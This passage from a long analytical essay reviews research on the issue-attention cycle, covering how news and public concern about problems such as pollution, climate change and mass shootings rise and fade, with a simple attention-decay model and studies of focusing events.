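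Michael Howlett, a Canadian political scientist, made harsher criticisms in 2000. He argued that stages in a fixed order form a line rather than a cycle, and that empirical studies had found no evidence of the cycles Downs described. Fortunato and Penteado think he was mistaken about the evidence, because several researchers had reported finding such cycles.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers define an issue. A single disaster, such as the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, rises and falls in the news roughly as Downs described, and then another disaster replaces it. Researchers who study each disaster separately will find short cycles, but those who study "the environment" may find that attention never goes away for long. Fortunato and Penteado complain that Downs was vague about whether he meant single events or broad subjects.

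A fall in attention is also too easy to find, because any set of numbers that varies will go down after its highest point. Someone who rolls a die until it shows a six and then rolls again will get a lower number five times out of six. Researchers who choose issues because they once filled the front pages will likewise tend to find a decline, even if the public never got bored. A useful test must measure where attention settles after the peak and how much of the problem is left by then.

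### Half a century of federal agencies

Peters and Hogwood studied where activity settled in the government rather than among the public. Using the *U.S. Government Manual*, they counted 2,071 changes in federal organisations from March 1933 to July 1982. They classified each change as an initiation (the government set up a new organisation), a termination (it closed one without replacing it) or a succession (it replaced one with another that did similar work). They preferred this measure to budgets, which can grow without political interest because more people qualify for a benefit.

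Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came at different times. Agriculture, commerce and public works peaked in the 1930s, during the New Deal, and defence peaked in the 1940s. Welfare and transport peaked in the 1960s, and energy and health in the 1970s. Not all the peaks were large. If an area's changes were spread evenly over the five decades, each decade would have 20 per cent of them, and the busiest decade for natural resources had 29 per cent. Natural resources also had an earlier peak in the 1930s.

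Peters and Hogwood then compared activity before and after the peak, which they could do only for areas that peaked in the middle of the period. They reported that in defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. They took this as support for Downs's view that a problem doesn't go back to where it started.

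The average deserves some caution. Their own figures show education at its highest in the 1970s, which leaves no later decade to compare. They also left out housing, which peaked in the 1940s. And their decades aren't equally long, because the 1930s start in 1933 and the 1970s run until the middle of 1982. Dividing their counts by the number of years gives a less tidy result:

| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak | Changes per year after the peak |
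|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transport | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Activity settled at a higher level in three areas and a lower level in two. Some of these numbers are small (international affairs had only seven changes before its peak), and the Cold War kept defence activity going. Housing looks less like an exception once one allows for the fall in activity across the whole government, from about 53 changes a year in the 1930s to about 35 a year after 1949. Government activity therefore often stays above its old level, but 66 per cent is a poor guide to how far above.

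None of this measures public interest directly. A reorganisation can strengthen a programme, weaken it or relocate it, and most citizens will never hear about it. The measure can also miss real changes. The Army Corps of Engineers greatly changed its approach to the environment without significantly changing its structure. After a peak, successions make up a larger share of the activity. In commerce, they rose from 38 per cent of changes in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood gave several reasons, including that governments which set up many organisations quickly make mistakes and have to fix them later.

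Peters and Hogwood compared this activity with public opinion using 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked people to name the country's most important problem. Public concern and government reorganisation peaked in the same decade in seven of the 12 policy areas that appeared in the answers. In another four, including the environment, reorganisation peaked in the decade after concern did. Decades are a crude unit, but the timing suggests that the government's response can continue after public concern declines, and may even peak then.

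The study counted no changes in environmental organisations before the 1960s, 11 in the 1960s, and 22 from 1970 to mid-1982. Its data ended too soon to show what happened afterwards to the environment, the issue that inspired the theory.

### Taco shells and front pages

Coverage is easier to follow from year to year. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, studied articles about genetically modified crops in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1978 to 2004. The biggest surge came in 2000. It began after Larry Bohlen, an environmentalist, had a laboratory test some Taco Bell taco shells for StarLink, a genetically modified corn that regulators had approved only for animal feed. He suspected it was getting into human food. When the laboratory found traces of StarLink, he searched a newspaper database for a reporter who might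 be interested.

The *Post* ran the story in September. Within days, Kraft Foods recalled the shells nationwide, and other companies later recalled millions of boxes of similar products. In December, reporters revealed that the Environmental Protection Agency had known about the contamination as early as 1997. The story involved a familiar food, a possible allergy and what looked like a cover-up, which made it a very strong trigger for alarmed discovery.

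The alarm never spread to the public, whose concern remained minimal in polls. Coverage of plant biotechnology reached a record but was still modest compared with coverage of other science and food subjects at the time. Regulators made only small changes. The story competed for attention with a disputed presidential election, and editors gave it mostly to business and science reporters instead of treating it as a political scandal.

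Nisbet and Huge used the case to explain why attention rises and falls, which they thought Downs had not done. Their explanation depends partly on who is making the decisions. While regulators and scientific advisers are in charge, few groups take part, the arguments stay technical and specialist reporters cover them. If the dispute moves to Congress or the White House, more groups join in, the arguments turn to ethics and blame, and political reporters and columnists begin covering it. Eventually the politicians agree on something and hand the details back to an agency, and most of the reporters stop covering the dispute.

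Downs would presumably classify the reporters' departure as the fourth stage. But if Nisbet and Huge are right, coverage can fall because politicians have delegated the problem, which may be what solving it requires. Whether the public has lost out then depends on what the agency does next. The StarLink episode also shows that coverage can rise and fall without public concern following it. The public was never very interested in StarLink, so the later drop in newspaper articles can't show that people got bored.

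In a 1999 study, Katherine McComas and James Shanahan examined articles about climate change in the same two American newspapers from 1980 to 1995. They found a cycle in the coverage and argued that it came from the way journalists build a story. Articles emphasised the dangers while coverage was increasing, and later focused more on disagreements between scientists and the cost of action. The growing attention to cost resembles Downs's third stage. McComas and Shanahan also said that Downs looked only at the features of an issue. Fortunato and Penteado think this was unfair, because Downs also discussed how the media try to keep an audience.

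In 2004, Dominique Brossard, McComas and Shanahan published a comparison of climate change coverage in the *New York Times* and the French newspaper *Le Monde*. The French coverage depended more on events, concentrated more on international relations and included a narrower range of views. This is a reason not to treat the American pattern as universal. Downs wrote only about American domestic problems, and he thought the optimism of the second stage was especially American.

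A study's start and end dates can also affect what it finds. A study that ended in the mid-1990s would have shown attention to climate change rising and falling once, apparently heading for the limbo that ends the cycle. But *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment* (Guber, 2020) describes 2007 as a very good year for activists who had spent most of two decades trying to bring climate change to public attention. The Media and Climate Change Observatory at the University of Colorado, which counts climate stories in newspapers around the world, recorded another peak around the Copenhagen summit in December 2009, then several quieter years, and a higher peak in 2021.

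That peak did not last either. Sky News, a British broadcaster, started the industry's first daily climate programme in April 2021, months before the Glasgow climate summit. *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?* (Hulme, 2022) reports that a year later the channel moved the programme from prime time to 3.30 in the afternoon. This was clearly a demotion, but 15 minutes every weekday was still more than Sky's viewers had before the programme existed, and the channel also promised a longer weekend programme.

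The record of media attention to the environment in the 1970s is much less clear, because contemporaries disagreed about what they had seen. In a 1995 column, Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist and writer, said that she had watched the media go through two full turns of the cycle on the environment, and that the excitement after the first Earth Day had lasted almost a decade. But *Environment an Enduring Concern*, published in Resources, the magazine of an American environmental research institute, stated that the subject had received no prominent media exposure since 1972, apart from coverage of the occasional oil spill. The disagreement suggests that counting articles is more reliable than relying on memory.

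### A priority or a worry

Polls seem to conflict on whether concern about the environment fell quickly after 1970 or hardly fell at all. The polling company Harris asked Americans to name the two or three biggest problems they wanted the president or Congress to do something about, and the share who mentioned pollution dropped sharply after 1970. Resources attributed the drop to the growing importance of other issues and to people's tendency to answer such questions with whatever dominates the news.

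But Lowe, Pinhey and Grimes (1980), in *Public Support for Environmental Protection*, found that support for environmental protection did not decline between 1973 and 1978 relative to support in ten other problem areas, even though the energy crisis began in that period and might have been expected to turn people against environmental rules. The two findings could both be right if most of the fall had already happened by 1973, or if the polls measured different things.

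When a survey asks people to name the country's biggest problems, fewer may name one issue simply because another has become more pressing. Suppose 20 people out of 100 say pollution is the most important problem. The next year there is a recession, and 15 of them name unemployment instead. Pollution has fallen from 20 per cent to 5, although all 20 may be just as worried about it. If so, a question about whether people worry about pollution would have given the same result in both years. Harris's question reduces this effect by allowing two or three answers, but doesn't remove it.

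People express much more concern when asked questions of this second kind. Ansolabehere and Konisky, two political scientists writing in *Boston Review*, reported that in Gallup's annual surveys up to 80 per cent or more of Americans said they worried a great deal or a fair amount about air pollution, water pollution and toxic waste. The figure for global warming was closer to 55 per cent in most years. When people had to say what mattered most, they put the economy and health care ahead of all these environmental problems. Downs's reasons would predict the gap between pollution and global warming, since pollution is easier to see, but the surveys don't show that visibility caused it.

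Poll questions about trade-offs show a different result again. In 2003, 47 per cent of Americans told Gallup that environmental protection should take priority over economic growth when the two conflict, and 42 per cent preferred growth. Steins (2003), in *Environmental Concerns On The Decline*, noted that this was the lowest share for the environment since Gallup first asked the question in 1984. Support for the environment had fallen, but more than 30 years after the first Earth Day it was still slightly ahead of support for growth. Of these polls, this one comes closest to testing Downs's third stage, because its question mentions the cost.

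The polls are less useful for explaining why people's priorities changed. Immerwahr (1999) reviewed American opinion for the research group Public Agenda and concluded that concern had fallen because people were frustrated by invisible, long-term problems such as global warming, not because they were apathetic. This fits Downs's claim that people lose interest because they are discouraged better than his claim that they get bored. It also suggests that concern about slow harms will tend to fade, since nearly all of them are long-term and many are invisible.

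Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment*, from the 1990s, offers a more cheerful explanation, which is that Americans turned to other subjects because they considered this one settled. On this account, they had come to agree that the environment needs protecting, and people who agree on a goal tend to leave the means to their elected representatives. Most people wanted toxic waste sites cleaned up, for example, but knew nothing about the arguments over the law that paid for it.

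The idea that people delegate environmental problems to their representatives has some merit. The National Academies' *Linking Science and Technology to Society's Environmental Goals* (1996) cites a survey in which slightly over 20 per cent of people called themselves active environmentalists, most of the rest were sympathetic but inactive, and almost no one was unsympathetic. But delegation works only if the representatives do what people want, and voters who have stopped paying attention are badly placed to check. Delegation also leaves the details to whoever still cares about them, which usually includes the companies that have to pay for the clean-up.

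Premise 4 is therefore well supported if "concern" means the priority people give a problem, which often falls while much of the problem remains. The evidence is considerably weaker if "concern" means worrying about the problem or wanting something done, because both can stay high for decades. Coverage also falls after it peaks, but coverage of climate change has risen again several times, and the later peaks did not simply repeat the first on a smaller scale.

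Even for the better-supported version of the cycle, few of these studies measured how much of the problem remained when interest declined. It is sensible for people to care less about pollution because the air is cleaner. Such a case would support premise 4 only if there were evidence that people lost interest faster than the air improved.

### What a peak leaves behind

Resources' *Environmental Issues of the 1980s* reports signs that concentrations of sulphur dioxide and suspended particles had fallen by about 20 per cent across the United States since 1970. There was less progress on carbon monoxide, ozone and nitrogen oxides, which come at least partly from cars, and the Los Angeles Basin remained badly polluted. This fits the argument of Downs, who had used cars as his example of a harm that persists because millions of people benefit from what causes it.

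Much of this period came after the share of Americans naming pollution as a top problem had dropped. In 1970, Congress had passed a far stronger Clean Air Act and President Nixon had set up the Environmental Protection Agency. The law and the agency both continued to operate when most people were thinking about inflation and petrol prices. As with particle pollution near Clairton, the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from regulation, since some factories would have closed or modernised anyway.

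The timing of Downs's third stage matters if a government has to set up lasting rules and agencies while people still care. Suppose a state's voters are furious about a bridge collapse, and the legislature can either pass a rough inspection law within six months or spend three years writing a good one. If Downs is right, voters will learn during those three years how much new inspectors cost, and many will lose interest before the vote. The rough law may then be better, provided legislators can repair it later. The many successions that Peters and Hogwood found suggest that governments often revise what they set up in a hurry.

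Institutions can fade too, though usually more slowly than news coverage. Downs's example of a body that outlived public attention was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of the War on Poverty. He noted in 1972 that it still existed and had some successful programmes, but had far less money than it would need to reduce poverty decisively. Congress replaced it with the smaller Community Services Administration in 1975 and abolished that agency in 1981. Head Start, a preschool programme created by the office, which had by then moved to another department, outlasted them both.

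## Why attention fades

Downs noted that newer problems draw attention away from older ones, but he didn't say how one problem displaces another or how long this takes. Later researchers have studied how problems compete for attention, and some have measured its decline day by day or minute by minute.

### Limited room

In *The rise and fall of social problems*, the American sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) treated public attention as a scarce resource. They described newspapers, parliaments, courts and campaign groups as public arenas in which problems compete for space. Each arena has a carrying capacity, which is the number of problems it can deal with at once. A front page holds only a few stories, and a parliamentary committee has a limited number of days for hearings. A war can therefore push bridge inspections off the front page even if no one has lost interest in them.

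Drama, novelty and fit with what a culture already cares about help a problem get attention. Novelty wears off, so a problem that depends on drama needs a steady supply of it. Hilgartner and Bosk thought this pressure leads campaigners to present the same condition as one problem after another. A campaigner for bridge inspections might talk about safety one year, jobs the next and corruption after that. This can keep the subject in the news, but readers may not realise that the three stories are about the same deteriorating bridges.

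The arenas also influence one another. A newspaper story can prompt a hearing, which gives reporters another story. When the hearings stop, reporters lose that material, so the links that helped draw attention to a problem can also make that attention fade faster.

The internet has added room for public problems. Maratea, in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, found that blogs had a larger carrying capacity than the traditional arenas. But readers don't have more time, so the extra space makes it easier to publish something about a slow harm and does much less to get a large audience to read it.

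### Long neglect and sudden change

Governments have the same shortage of attention, although they rarely lack information. In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argued that interest groups, agencies, academics and journalists give American policymakers more information than they can use. Policymakers ignore some of it and give other parts too much weight. Jones and Baumgartner thought every complex institution does this, because the people in it can't attend to everything.

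Part of the filtering happens in small policy communities of officials, legislators and interest groups who work on one subject and share a view of it. The political scientists Jones and Baumgartner gave the example of pesticides, where people who wanted more agricultural production once treated environmental damage as irrelevant, so information about it had little effect on policy. Such a community can resist outside information for years. When outsiders gain influence, policy may change a great deal at once, which Jones and Baumgartner called a punctuation.

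For example, suppose the amount a state needs to spend on bridge inspections rises by $1 million each year as the bridges age, but changing the budget takes so much effort that legislators act only when the shortfall reaches $10 million. Spending stays flat for nine years and jumps by $10 million in the tenth. Someone who looked only at the tenth year might call this an overreaction, but the increase just covers the shortfall. If a bridge collapse frightened legislators into adding $25 million instead, $15 million of that would be an overreaction.

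A slow harm can stay below the threshold for government action for a long time, even if officials have the figures on file. In that case, better measurement won't help much unless someone can get the figures onto the agenda. Jones and Baumgartner were still fairly optimistic, because they thought democracies do respond to information eventually, though "imperfectly and in fits and starts".

### How quickly coverage falls

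American mass shootings provide some of the clearest measurements of fading attention, because there have been many and each has an exact date. The Trace (2018), a news site that covers gun violence, searched coverage in about 63,000 publications after eight shootings for terms such as "gun control". On average, articles using these terms peaked at about 2 per cent of all articles in the first few days and were almost back to their usual level after two weeks.

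The subject can disappear even faster from cable television. After a gunman attacked a music festival in Las Vegas in October 2017, The Trace counted how often six networks mentioned the shooting or the gunman. They did so in 1.3 per cent of sentences on 2 October, 0.31 per cent five days later and 0.03 per cent two weeks after the attack. These figures imply that coverage halved about every two and a half days. None of the six networks mentioned the shooting on 24 October, although it was the deadliest mass shooting in modern American history.

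More recent data also show a short burst of coverage. *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events* (Lugos and Gruppi, 2026) is based on 126,602 articles from around the time of 12 American disasters and attacks between 2019 and 2025. Daily volume peaked five days after the event, at about 8 per cent of the articles for disasters and 9 per cent for violence, and returned to its baseline of about 3 per cent after ten days. An even spread over the study's 38 days would have been 2.6 per cent a day. The late peak is puzzling given the Las Vegas figures, though the two studies measured different things. Combining fires and hurricanes that last for days with shootings that last for minutes could not explain it, because violent events also peaked on the fifth day.

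Most subjects don't last even that long at the top of the news. *What Gets Media Attention and How Media Attention Evolves Over Time* (2017) measured how many days in a row a topic stayed among the ten most covered in each of 196 countries. The median was one day and the average was 2.38 days. A topic on its first day in the top ten had a 31 per cent chance of being there the next day. The paper applies that figure to any topic in today's top ten, but the average run implies a chance of about 58 per cent, because topics with long runs make up more of each day's list. Terrorism stayed in the top ten in Syria for 104 days, so a subject can last when there are new events to report.

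*Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (2016) tested whether deadlier air crashes hold people's interest for longer, using visits to Wikipedia articles about the crashes. After an initial surge, visits fell exponentially, halving at about regular intervals. Neither the rate of this decline nor the length of the first phase of attention varied significantly with the number of deaths. This is discouraging for slow harms, since it suggests that greater damage doesn't by itself make attention last longer.

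### Boredom or a place on the page

Attention could fall because people lose interest in old stories or because they stop coming across them. In *Novelty and Collective Attention*, Wu and Huberman (2007) studied this question by tracking 1,110 popular stories minute by minute on Digg, a website where users submitted news stories and voted for the ones they liked.

In Wu and Huberman's model, a story gains votes in proportion to the number it already has, because people who know about it tell others. A novelty factor that starts at one and falls towards zero slows this growth. The factor fell below 0.03 after three hours. It followed a stretched exponential, a curve that drops quickly at first and then takes longer and longer to halve. They gave it a half-life of 69 minutes, meaning the time a story takes to use up half of its total novelty.

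*An individual-based model of collective attention* (2009) reports the same burst and slow decline in later data, covering 1,137 popular Digg stories from July 2007. But neither result shows that boredom caused the decline. A story usually stayed on Digg's front page for one to two hours, close to the half-life Wu and Huberman found. They acknowledged that stories gain attention more slowly partly because they lose their prominent position.

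*Attention and Visibility in an Information Rich World* (2013) tried to separate the two explanations. Users pay more attention to whatever is near the top of the screen, so a message gets harder to find as newer ones push it down. Once the analysis accounted for this, a link's age did not seem to make Twitter users less likely to respond to it. The evidence from Digg was less clear, because the data covered only the period before a story reached the front page, usually less than a day.

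An editor who puts last month's pollution story back at the top of the page will achieve little if readers are bored with it, but many of them might read it if they had simply stopped seeing it. Evidence from Digg and Twitter can't settle which explanation is right for newspapers, and a few hours is too short a time to tire of a problem like pollution.

Public attention may also be shifting faster than it used to. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, recorded the 50 most used hashtags on Twitter in every hour from 2013 to 2016. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Average peak use changed little, but hashtags rose to their peak and fell from it more steeply. The study found similar changes in Google searches, Reddit comments, film ticket sales and, over a century, books.

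Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues explained this with a model in which topics compete for a fixed amount of attention. A topic grows because people imitate one another, then declines as they get bored from seeing so much of it, which frees attention for other topics. If people produce and consume content faster, each topic rises and falls more quickly. Changing that one rate was enough to reproduce the Twitter data, which makes the explanation plausible, though other models might fit as well. The researchers found no clear acceleration in Wikipedia visits or citations of scientific papers, so people may not be losing patience with everything.

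### The level that attention falls to

Attention rarely falls at a constant rate. Scholars of collective memory distinguish communicative memory, which people sustain by talking to each other, from cultural memory, which depends on records such as books and archives. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) describes earlier research that fitted both with the sum of two exponential curves, one falling quickly and the other slowly. That research used citations of papers and patents, and online attention to songs, films and biographies. The fast phase was shortest for music, at about 5.6 years, and longest for biographies, at 20 to 30 years.

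Those periods are far too long for news. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* warns that yearly curves may not apply over days, and proposes a separate model based on daily Wikipedia visits.

*Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) offers a better comparison for news coverage. It tracked mentions of 2,362 people for 400 days after they died. A rapidly falling curve added to a constant level fit the mentions best. In the news, the burst caused by the death dropped below the constant level after 14 days, and after 31 days it made up only a quarter of all mentions. The constant level seems to reflect how well known the person already was. If coverage of problems follows the same pattern, a slow harm that was never well known will get little coverage after its first two weeks in the news.

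### When reporters stay

Some alarms do lead to lasting coverage. In *Making the News* (2013), the American political scientist Amber Boydstun argued that news organisations have an alarm mode, in which reporters rush to a new story, and a patrol mode, in which they stay on the subject and look into related questions. An alarm on its own produces a brief spike in coverage. If reporters start patrolling after the alarm, coverage can stay high because they keep finding related stories. After a bridge collapse, for example, they might look at other bridges, then at the inspectors and then at the budget.

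Boydstun later worked with Anne Hardy and Stefaan Walgrave on media storms, which are sudden surges in coverage of one event or issue that take up a large share of the news for some time. During a storm, editors accept related stories they would normally reject, and news organisations copy one another because they don't want to miss the main story. A slow harm can get more coverage if it is related to the event that set off the storm, but may lose coverage if it isn't.

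Coverage of the February 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, fits this account. The share of articles mentioning gun control first peaked at 4 per cent, twice the usual figure, and stayed above 2 per cent for nearly three weeks. Students then organised a national walkout and a march, and the share reached almost 9 per cent on the day of the march. The Trace found that over three months, gun control was mentioned 2.5 times as often as after earlier shootings, but by the end of that period the difference had shrunk to 10 per cent.

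One policy, the extreme risk protection order, stayed in the news for longer. It allows a court to temporarily take guns away from a person it considers dangerous, and many people thought such an order could have prevented the Parkland shooting. *News media coverage of extreme risk protection order policies* reports that over a third of the 2018 articles mentioning these orders appeared in the six weeks after the shooting. But coverage declined slowly and remained above its earlier level all year, perhaps because state after state was considering a law, which gave reporters something definite to follow.

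The influence of politics on coverage is clearer after the 2012 shooting at an elementary school in Newtown, Connecticut. In *Media coverage of gun control since Newtown*, Hayes counted weekly stories about gun control in more than 500 news outlets. Coverage declined after several weeks, rose again in April 2013 when the Senate debated background checks, and nearly stopped when the bill failed. In September, a gunman killed 12 people at the Navy Yard in Washington. News outlets ran 600 stories mentioning gun control that week, less than half as many as in the week of the Senate vote. Pew Research Center also found that attention to the gun debate closely followed some of President Obama's actions and remarks.

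Hayes concluded that a tragedy gets gun control into the news only when political action also seems possible. In a passage quoted by Sides, another political scientist, he added that journalists struggle to make a story out of consensus, so policy issues tend to get sustained attention only when the parties are fighting loudly. This fits Bennett's idea of indexing, though Parkland may be a partial exception, since students rather than elected officials revived the coverage.

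### A simple model

A small calculation shows how much the timing of events can matter. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that each event adds *a* units of attention to a problem, that this attention then halves every *h* weeks, and that events arrive at a rate of *r* per week. Adding up the attention from one event over its whole decline gives *a* × *h* / ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Multiplying by the rate gives the long-run average:

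average attention = *a* × *r* × *h* / ln 2

Let *a* be 10 units and *h* be two weeks. Each event is then worth about 28.9 units of attention for one week. One problem produces an event every four weeks and another produces one a year:

| | Event every four weeks | Event once a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 7.2 | 0.55 |
| Just after an event | 13.3 | 10 |
| Just before the next event | 3.3 | almost 0 |

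The first problem gets 13 times as much attention as the second, regardless of how much damage each does, because the formula doesn't include damage. If the second problem killed a hundred times as many people, the ratio would still be 13 unless the extra deaths made its events larger or more frequent. A harm that produced no events would get no attention.

Attention to the frequent problem never falls below 3.3 units, so a legislator who needs six months to pass a law can count on some interest throughout. Attention to the yearly problem falls below one unit within seven weeks and stays there for the other 45 weeks of the year.

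A half-life of two weeks is on the long side. With the two and a half days implied by the Las Vegas coverage, the averages fall to about 1.3 and 0.1, but the ratio is still 13. Similarly, if faster turnover on social media cut every topic's half-life by a third, both problems would lose a third of their attention and the ratio would stay the same, though the yearly problem would spend even more of the year with little attention.

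### What the model leaves out

People may get used to repeated events. Kelly McBride, a media ethicist at the Poynter Institute quoted by LAist, thinks Americans have become so numb to mass shootings that a large number of deaths is no longer enough to make one national news. *Death Across the News Spectrum* (Pelled, Lukito and colleagues, 2021) cites a count in which the average gap between mass shootings fell from 282 days to 74. In the model, the shorter gap would nearly quadruple the attention they get, but the increase would be smaller if editors and readers are growing numb. Still, the frequent problem in the table would lose its whole advantage only if each of its events drew just a thirteenth as much attention as the yearly one.

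The evidence for numbness is mixed. TheWrap's *Mass Shootings and Media* describes coverage as shrinking, but it cites a count in which most of ten shootings stayed on the front page of the *New York Times* for six days, which shows that coverage was brief without showing a decline. A church shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, five weeks after the one in Las Vegas, barely registered in the news. Fatigue could explain that, but so could the shooting's connection to domestic violence. A campaigner quoted by The Trace said that the media had tended to lose interest in shootings once such a connection emerged.

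*Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans' engagement with gun policy* (Reny, Newman and colleagues, 2023) compared what people did just before and just after 44 shootings between 2011 and 2021. After the ten with the most coverage, Google searches for "gun control" rose by an average of 2.18 standard deviations, a very large jump. Petition signatures and donations also rose for gun control, but not for gun rights. The 20 shootings with the least coverage had almost no effect on searches. So the public still reacts when a shooting gets heavy coverage. Editors could still have grown numb to shootings, because any they ignored would be among the 20 with the least coverage.

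How much coverage an event gets also depends on who the victims are. Pelled and colleagues studied coverage of 59 mass shootings from 2012 to 2014 in six news outlets. In all six, coverage increased with the number of victims who were not Black. In moderate and conservative outlets, it fell as the number of Black victims rose. Two problems that produce events equally often can therefore get very different amounts of attention.

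The model also treats each event separately, although a new event can renew attention to an old one. *Memory Remains* (2016) measured this with Wikipedia articles about aircraft accidents. A new crash increased visits to articles about earlier crashes, and together these extra visits exceeded the visits to the new crash's own article. The effect reached back about 45 years. It depended on how closely the two crashes were connected, and it grew more than proportionally with the attention the old one had already received. Revival therefore favours problems that were once famous, and a slow harm that people have never heard of has no earlier attention to revive.

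Finally, organisations can keep attention on a problem between events. *Celebrity status*, a blog post quoting the researchers Geels and Penna, summarises the hierarchy of problems that Hilgartner and Bosk proposed. A few problems reach celebrity status, and most get little attention. A middle group, larger than the first, gets some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups work to maintain it.

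In the model, this work would add a constant amount to the average. A steady 0.55 units, about an eighteenth of what an event adds when it happens, would double the yearly problem's average. More usefully, that attention would continue through the 45 weeks when hardly anyone is thinking about the last event. But somebody has to pay for the work every week, and donations may also fall when the problem is out of the news.

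## How slow harms do reach the news

Newspapers have put smoking, ozone loss and climate change on their front pages many times. Premise 2 is therefore false if it means that slow harms cannot get heavy coverage. These examples don't refute the weaker reading, that slow harms get less coverage than sudden harms of equal size, because they don't show how many slow harms went uncovered. They do show that slow harms usually reach the news because somebody gives reporters an event to write about.

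Even well-known problems tend to need a recent event to get into the news. In April 2021 CJR, the magazine of Columbia University's journalism school, pointed out that police brutality, gun violence, climate change and attacks on voting rights had all appeared in the news in the same week, each "pegged" to something recent. One of the pegs for police brutality was Derek Chauvin's conviction for murdering George Floyd.

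### Focusing events

Political scientists call an occurrence that draws attention to an existing problem a focusing event. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 and used it loosely enough to include a symbol that catches on or a politician's own experience. Thomas Birkland narrowed it so that researchers could measure it. In his definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, applied to COVID-19, a potential focusing event:

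- is sudden and relatively rare
- does harm, or reveals that harm is possible in future
- concentrates the harm on one area or one community
- becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time.

Birkland added the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he reported that most focusing events change which issues dominate a policy field. They can also mobilise interest groups, some of which try to widen the issue while others try to contain it.

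A slow harm fails the first condition. It often fails the last too, because a company or agency may have the figures for years before the public does. A slow harm can still become linked to a focusing event, as pollution from the Clairton coke plant did when a valve burst there.

COVID-19 is a harder case because it dominated the news even though, as DeLeo and colleagues argued, it was neither sudden nor confined to one area, and American health officials knew about it before the public. They counted mentions of new diseases in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* in each quarter from 1995 to 2020. An extra 1.7 million COVID-19 cases in a quarter was associated with about twice as many entries in the *Record* and about 30 times as many stories in the *Times*. The article gives increases of 70 per cent and over 300 per cent, but these are coefficients of a logarithmic model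 misread as percentages. The data cover only nine months of the pandemic, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the rise in coverage was plainly enormous.

So an event doesn't have to be sudden to dominate the news. COVID-19 was still quick compared with soil erosion, and DeLeo and colleagues suggest that how fast cases accumulate matters as much as how a crisis begins. Avian influenza was slower. It lasted for years, never infecting more than 120 people in any one year, and policymakers used the time to revise emergency plans and vaccine liability rules. It is encouraging that officials responded to figures before a disaster, although the threat they feared was a sudden pandemic.

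Focusing events may also be losing some of their power to attract attention. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* measured Google searches for 18 hurricanes and found significantly less interest in those that struck during or after the pandemic. The study covered only six storms in each period, though, so differences between the storms could explain part of the fall.

### Accidents and scandals

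Harvey Molotch and Marilyn Lester, two American sociologists, published a different classification in 1974. They asked whether anyone had meant the thing to happen, and whether the people responsible for it were also the ones who publicised it. The answers give four kinds of news event:

| | The people responsible publicise it | Somebody else publicises it |
|---|---|---|
| **They meant to do it** | Routine event, such as a press conference | Scandal, such as a leaked memo |
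| **They did not mean to do it** | Serendipity, such as a lucky find presented as good planning | Accident, such as an oil spill |

Most news consists of routine events, which favour people who can call a press conference and expect reporters to come. Accidents and scandals are different because the people responsible would rather have kept them quiet. They may not have an explanation ready, and reporters start asking about arrangements that nobody had thought worth a story.

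Molotch and Lester studied the oil spill at Santa Barbara, California. On 28 January 1969 a well blew out beneath a Union Oil platform, and oil soon covered the beaches. It then emerged that federal regulators had let the company line the well with less protective steel casing than the rules normally required. Before the spill, it would have been very hard to get a newspaper to report such a small administrative decision.

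In *Noticias accidentales*, the Spanish version of a study first published in 1975, Molotch and Lester used the Santa Barbara newspaper as a record of what papers elsewhere could have printed about the spill. They found that federal officials and business spokesmen got into the national coverage more easily than conservationists and local officials did. President Nixon visited the beach within two months, a routine event in the middle of an accident. The local paper was a better baseline than Galtung and Ruge had, but the comparison can't reveal anything the local reporters also missed.

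### Five ways to give a process a date

The ozone hole became news through satellite maps. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would gradually destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. American newspapers covered the argument over spray cans, and the United States banned most of those using the gases in 1978, but public attention then faded. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had dropped by more than a third in about a decade. NASA's maps soon showed the loss as a purple patch over the whole continent. The "hole" is a region where ozone gets very thin every spring, but the maps gave it a visible edge and location.

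In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the gases. The maps deserve only part of the credit, because diplomats were negotiating and chemical companies were looking for substitutes before the maps appeared. The theory had predicted a slow, worldwide loss, not a hole over Antarctica, so the maps were news partly because the situation was worse than scientists had expected.

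Television can do something similar by showing the most extreme part of a process. In March 1984 Ethiopia's relief commission warned that about five million people were at risk of starvation. British television showed the famine that summer, and a charity appeal raised millions of pounds. But the famine became a world story only after 23 October, when the BBC broadcast a report by Michael Buerk and the cameraman Mohamed Amin from Korem, where thousands of starving people had gathered. The report showed, in one place on one morning, hunger that had spread over several provinces and more than a year. Stations around the world broadcast the film, and the Live Aid concerts followed in July 1985.

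Waiting for an extreme is a terrible way to detect a famine, since by then many people are dead or too weak to save. News values were only partly to blame for the delay, because the Ethiopian government had also kept most foreign journalists away from the famine areas while it prepared to celebrate the tenth anniversary of its revolution in September.

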